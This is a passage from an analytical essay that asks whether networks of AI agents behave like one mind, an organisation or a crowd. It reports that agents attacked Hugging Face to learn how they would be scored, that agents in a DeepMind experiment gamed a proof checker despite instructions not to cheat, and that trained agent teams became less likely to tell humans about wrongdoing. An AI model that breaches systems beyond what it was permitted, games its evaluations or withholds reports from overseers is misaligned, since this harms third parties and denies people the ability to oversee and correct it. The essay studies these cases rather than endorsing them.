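| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majorities aren't. The group accepts P, accepts Q, and denies that both are true. A different voting threshold wouldn't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can always give complete and consistent answers if it meets these conditions:

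- It works for any consistent views the members might hold.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It decides every claim in the same way, using only the members' judgements on that claim.

A premise-based rule gives up the last condition. The agents vote only on P and Q, and the group derives the rest from those votes. In the example, the group accepts both claims and prints the warning, although two of the three agents oppose printing it.

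Suppose instead that agents 2 and 3 had rejected both P and Q. The vote on "P and Q" would still be one to two, but the premise-based rule would now reject the warning. So the members' votes on "P and Q" don't determine the group's judgement of it, which is what List and Pettit mean when they say that the group's judgement isn't reducible to the members' judgements. The group's judgement still depends entirely on the members' judgements of P and of Q, so List and Pettit's argument doesn't require a separate group mind.

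The rule has drawbacks. If there are three premises and each of three agents rejects a different one, the group accepts a conclusion that every member rejects. Somebody also has to decide which claims count as premises. And an agent that wants to prevent the warning can vote against P even if it believes P is true.

The rule also changes which mistakes the group makes. Suppose each agent judges each claim correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how often the group makes the right decision about the warning.

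| The truth | Premise-based rule | Vote on the warning alone |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q are both true | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one is true | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Neither is true | 98.9% | 99.5% |

The premise-based rule misses fewer necessary warnings but produces slightly more unnecessary ones. Voting only on the warning also avoids contradiction, but if the group decides against a warning, the regulator can't tell doctors which claim it rejected.

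A network of agents could easily produce the contradictory report if a program only counted votes on each claim. The network needs a suitable rule or an agent that compares the results to avoid this, so consistent judgements across many connected claims are a sign of organisation. A single agent would have all three claims in one context window, where it might notice the contradiction.

### The Hugging Face incident

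OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of cybersecurity exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an agent with an impossible exercise posted a request for help on 8 July where others could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their exercises.

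Most of the agents were probably copies of one model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to an internal research model. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

The table lists some of the investigators' findings, with details from a summary by MINT Research, and the description that each favours.

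| Finding | Description it favours |
|---|---|
| Agents gave each other assignments, and those who received them often delegated parts | Organisation |
| Agents used the words HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" to manage shared tools | Organisation |
| During the attack, agents specialised in separate "lanes" under several coordinators | Organisation |
| Some agents gave up their own exercises to get information for the others | One mind, or an organisation with a tribe's loyalty |
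| Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 apparently had the same motive | One mind, or a crowd of copies |
| Agents duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict | Crowd, or a poorly run organisation |
| One agent refused to join the attack | Crowd or organisation |

The strongest evidence for an organisation is that one agent began assigning work to others. It arrived about ten hours after the first post, with the same exercise as the agent that had started the board. It had a much larger budget, and the earlier agent gave it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent soon complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began handing out tasks. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

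But it was never the only coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that its share of all assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent on 11 July, as other coordinators became more active.

The sacrifices seem to fit Krueger's comparison with bees only in part. One agent weighed a request to give up its exercise and concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". But other agents had the job of finding such volunteers and sometimes put considerable pressure on them, which one mind wouldn't have to do with its own parts. Many volunteers also had little budget left or thought they had already lost their chance of a good score, so they gave up less than it appears.

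The shared motive is weak evidence for one mind. Copies of a model that face the same problem and read the same posts may reach the same conclusion without forming a single mind. They can also share a mistake. The agents believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they spent days trying to deal with this check, but OpenAI wasn't running one. MINT Research reports that OpenAI found the work hadn't improved the agents' scores.

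The rules for shared tools worked unevenly. One agent announced a countdown and looked for precedents before it overwrote an absent colleague's file, while another allowed about forty seconds for objections. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically and sent 429 signed messages in a day. These practices give some support to Morris's view that the agents were developing institutions. The signatures also count against the idea that the network is one mind, because the parts of one mind wouldn't need to prove their identity to each other. But at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it, so the agents may have copied the form of an institution without making it work reliably.

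### How far to trust the evidence

The investigators had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work and only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say the text explains any removal that was important to their conclusions.

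Motives are harder to establish than actions, because an agent's written reasoning may not show why it acted, as Newport points out in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*. Counting signed messages doesn't require interpreting that reasoning.

Farrell and Shalizi give another reason for caution in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They see AI as a huge store of human stories and practical knowledge that can act out its own narratives. If so, agents may talk like a tribe because people have written a great deal about tribes. The assignments and shared tools had real effects wherever the agents learned to use them, but the agents' talk of loyalty would be weak evidence of how strongly the group held together.

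In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, Rao describes how some people see the incident as the beginnings of a machine civilisation, while others see an ordinary security failure caused by badly isolated software. Both can be partly true, because the first view concerns what the agents did together and the second concerns why they were able to do it.

It is also uncertain how much the group achieved by cooperating. Wijk and colleagues believe it reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent couldn't have reached alone. Some of its experiments were likely to end an agent's run, so a lone agent couldn't have used the results. But nobody tested a single agent with the same total budget, and the investigators say they can't easily tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

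### Copies that disagreed about cheating

A Google DeepMind experiment is better evidence against the single-mind description. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes how 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems under instructions not to cheat. The agents could post on a board, send each other private messages, and read every accepted proof in a shared library.

In about an hour, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. One then discovered how to get false proofs accepted, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. The researchers sorted the agents by what they did:

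- 9 per cent used the trick.
- 5 per cent hesitated at first, then used it too.
- 24 per cent refused and protested.
- 62 per cent never noticed it.

One protester stopped work until the organisers restored integrity, and several suggested ways to fix the scoring. The protesters could not remove false proofs or punish the agents that submitted them, and nobody was watching the channel for complaints.

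These agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating, but they did opposite things, so it is hard to call them one mind. The agents that switched to cheating resemble Bariach and Law's captains, because they had seen cheats get credit for problems they were still trying to solve honestly. The protests show that the group had norms, but it had no way to enforce them.

At OpenAI, by contrast, 533 agents were active on the message board when the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in. One possible reason is that DeepMind's agents competed for a limited number of problems, while OpenAI's could all benefit from the same discovery. Copies may act together mainly when their incentives align. The comparison can't establish this, though, because the models, instructions and tasks also differed, and most of DeepMind's agents never had to decide whether to cheat.

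### What training changes in an organisation

Avalon-M1, the model that General Reasoning trained for teamwork, gives more direct evidence for the economists' view. Zarov and colleagues gave each group a chief executive from the start, but during training the agents also developed a layer between the chief executive and the other workers. In software-building tasks, the share of hired agents who led others rose from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent. At 11 per cent, an organisation with eight hires would have just under one lead on average. These leads did much of the engineering and became the main source of information for their teams.

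The share of attempts in which agents reviewed each other's work also rose during training, from 40 to 67 per cent. The share of opening plans that divided the work by component fell from 71 to 36 per cent, while the share with separate stages for building, testing and reviewing rose from 22 to 49 per cent. Zarov and colleagues found such changes on tasks outside the training set too.

All the agents had the same weights and the same reward. They could follow a channel in full, receive only snippets or mute it, and they could open a complete record of any other agent's work. The usefulness of a layer of leads suggests that shared weights and aims were not enough to make them one mind. They had separate context windows, and reading everything would have left each agent less time for the task, so they had a reason to organise.

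The organisations also became less open with people. Zarov and colleagues tested the agents at different stages of training in scenarios involving a takeover, a cyberattack and a doctored safety report. No agent took control from humans or joined the cyberattack, and at every stage at least 99 per cent of the engineers refused to sign the report. But in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, agents became less likely to tell humans what was happening. In the safety-report scenario, reporting fell partway through training and then recovered.

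Zarov and colleagues call this pattern "organisational insularity". They suggest that it arose because training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. Employees can also refuse to take part in wrongdoing without reporting it. But a single agent might also report less often if its training didn't reward reporting, so the decline doesn't by itself favour describing the group as an organisation. Training one agent on the same tasks would help show whether the group matters.

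Something similar happened in the July incident. MINT Research notes that a search of the agents' records found only three to six that considered telling a human, and none that told one. A supervisor who checks only whether agents refuse harmful requests would miss this failure to report.

### What would separate the descriptions

A company can replace all its staff and still pursue the same business, because its aims are in its contracts, roles and records. Researchers could test whether a network's aims persist in the same way by letting a group of agents choose an aim that nobody had assigned, then changing one thing at a time. The table shows what should happen to the aim if the network is one mind, an organisation or a crowd, assuming that a single mind's aims come from the weights its agents share.

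| Change | One mind | Organisation | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the agents with a different model but keep the records and roles | It disappears | It persists | It depends on the new members |
| Start new copies of the same model without the records | It returns | It disappears | It returns if the incentives are the same |
| Keep everything but reward members for pursuing something else | It persists at first | It persists while the rules hold | It changes quickly |

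OpenAI has already accidentally made a change like the one in the second row. According to One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents*, agents first created a message board in May 2026. OpenAI later rebuilt the service that held it, which erased the board, and new agents started another in July. They had no messages from the old board, so the habit of cooperating didn't depend on records. It could have come from the weights or from being in the same situation.

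Training makes this harder to interpret. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the incident, and Wijk and colleagues note that agents had used such boards during training. If using the boards helped some agents earn rewards, later versions of the model could have inherited the habit through their weights, which would be a kind of institutional memory without written records.

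The end of the incident is even less clear. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. An organisation might become less active like this after losing its leaders, but the group had also lost many ordinary members, and the attack hadn't produced the information the agents wanted. Researchers could test this more cleanly by stopping only the coordinators. If other agents took over their roles and continued from the records, the group would look much more like an organisation.

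Researchers could also test consistency by asking different parts of a network to judge P, Q and "P and Q", and then asking the network for one report. They could check whether any agent noticed a contradiction, and which agent or rule resolved it.

### Who answers for the group

The right description may differ between networks. Avalon-M1's agents have one owner and one reward. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects agents that belong to different people and companies to negotiate prices, make bookings and decide which applications reach a shortlist. These agents would have no common employer. Each platform might govern its own agents strictly while nobody could settle disputes between platforms. He suggests dividing powers among several institutions, as markets do.

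Someone harmed by a network needs to know whom to hold responsible. List compares AI systems with corporations, which he regards as an earlier kind of artificial agent. When a company causes harm but no employee is individually liable, the law can make the company itself pay. He doesn't claim that all of this carries over to AI, because it is unclear what a court could take from an AI system in place of a company's assets. If a network is a crowd with many owners, there may be no single group to sue.
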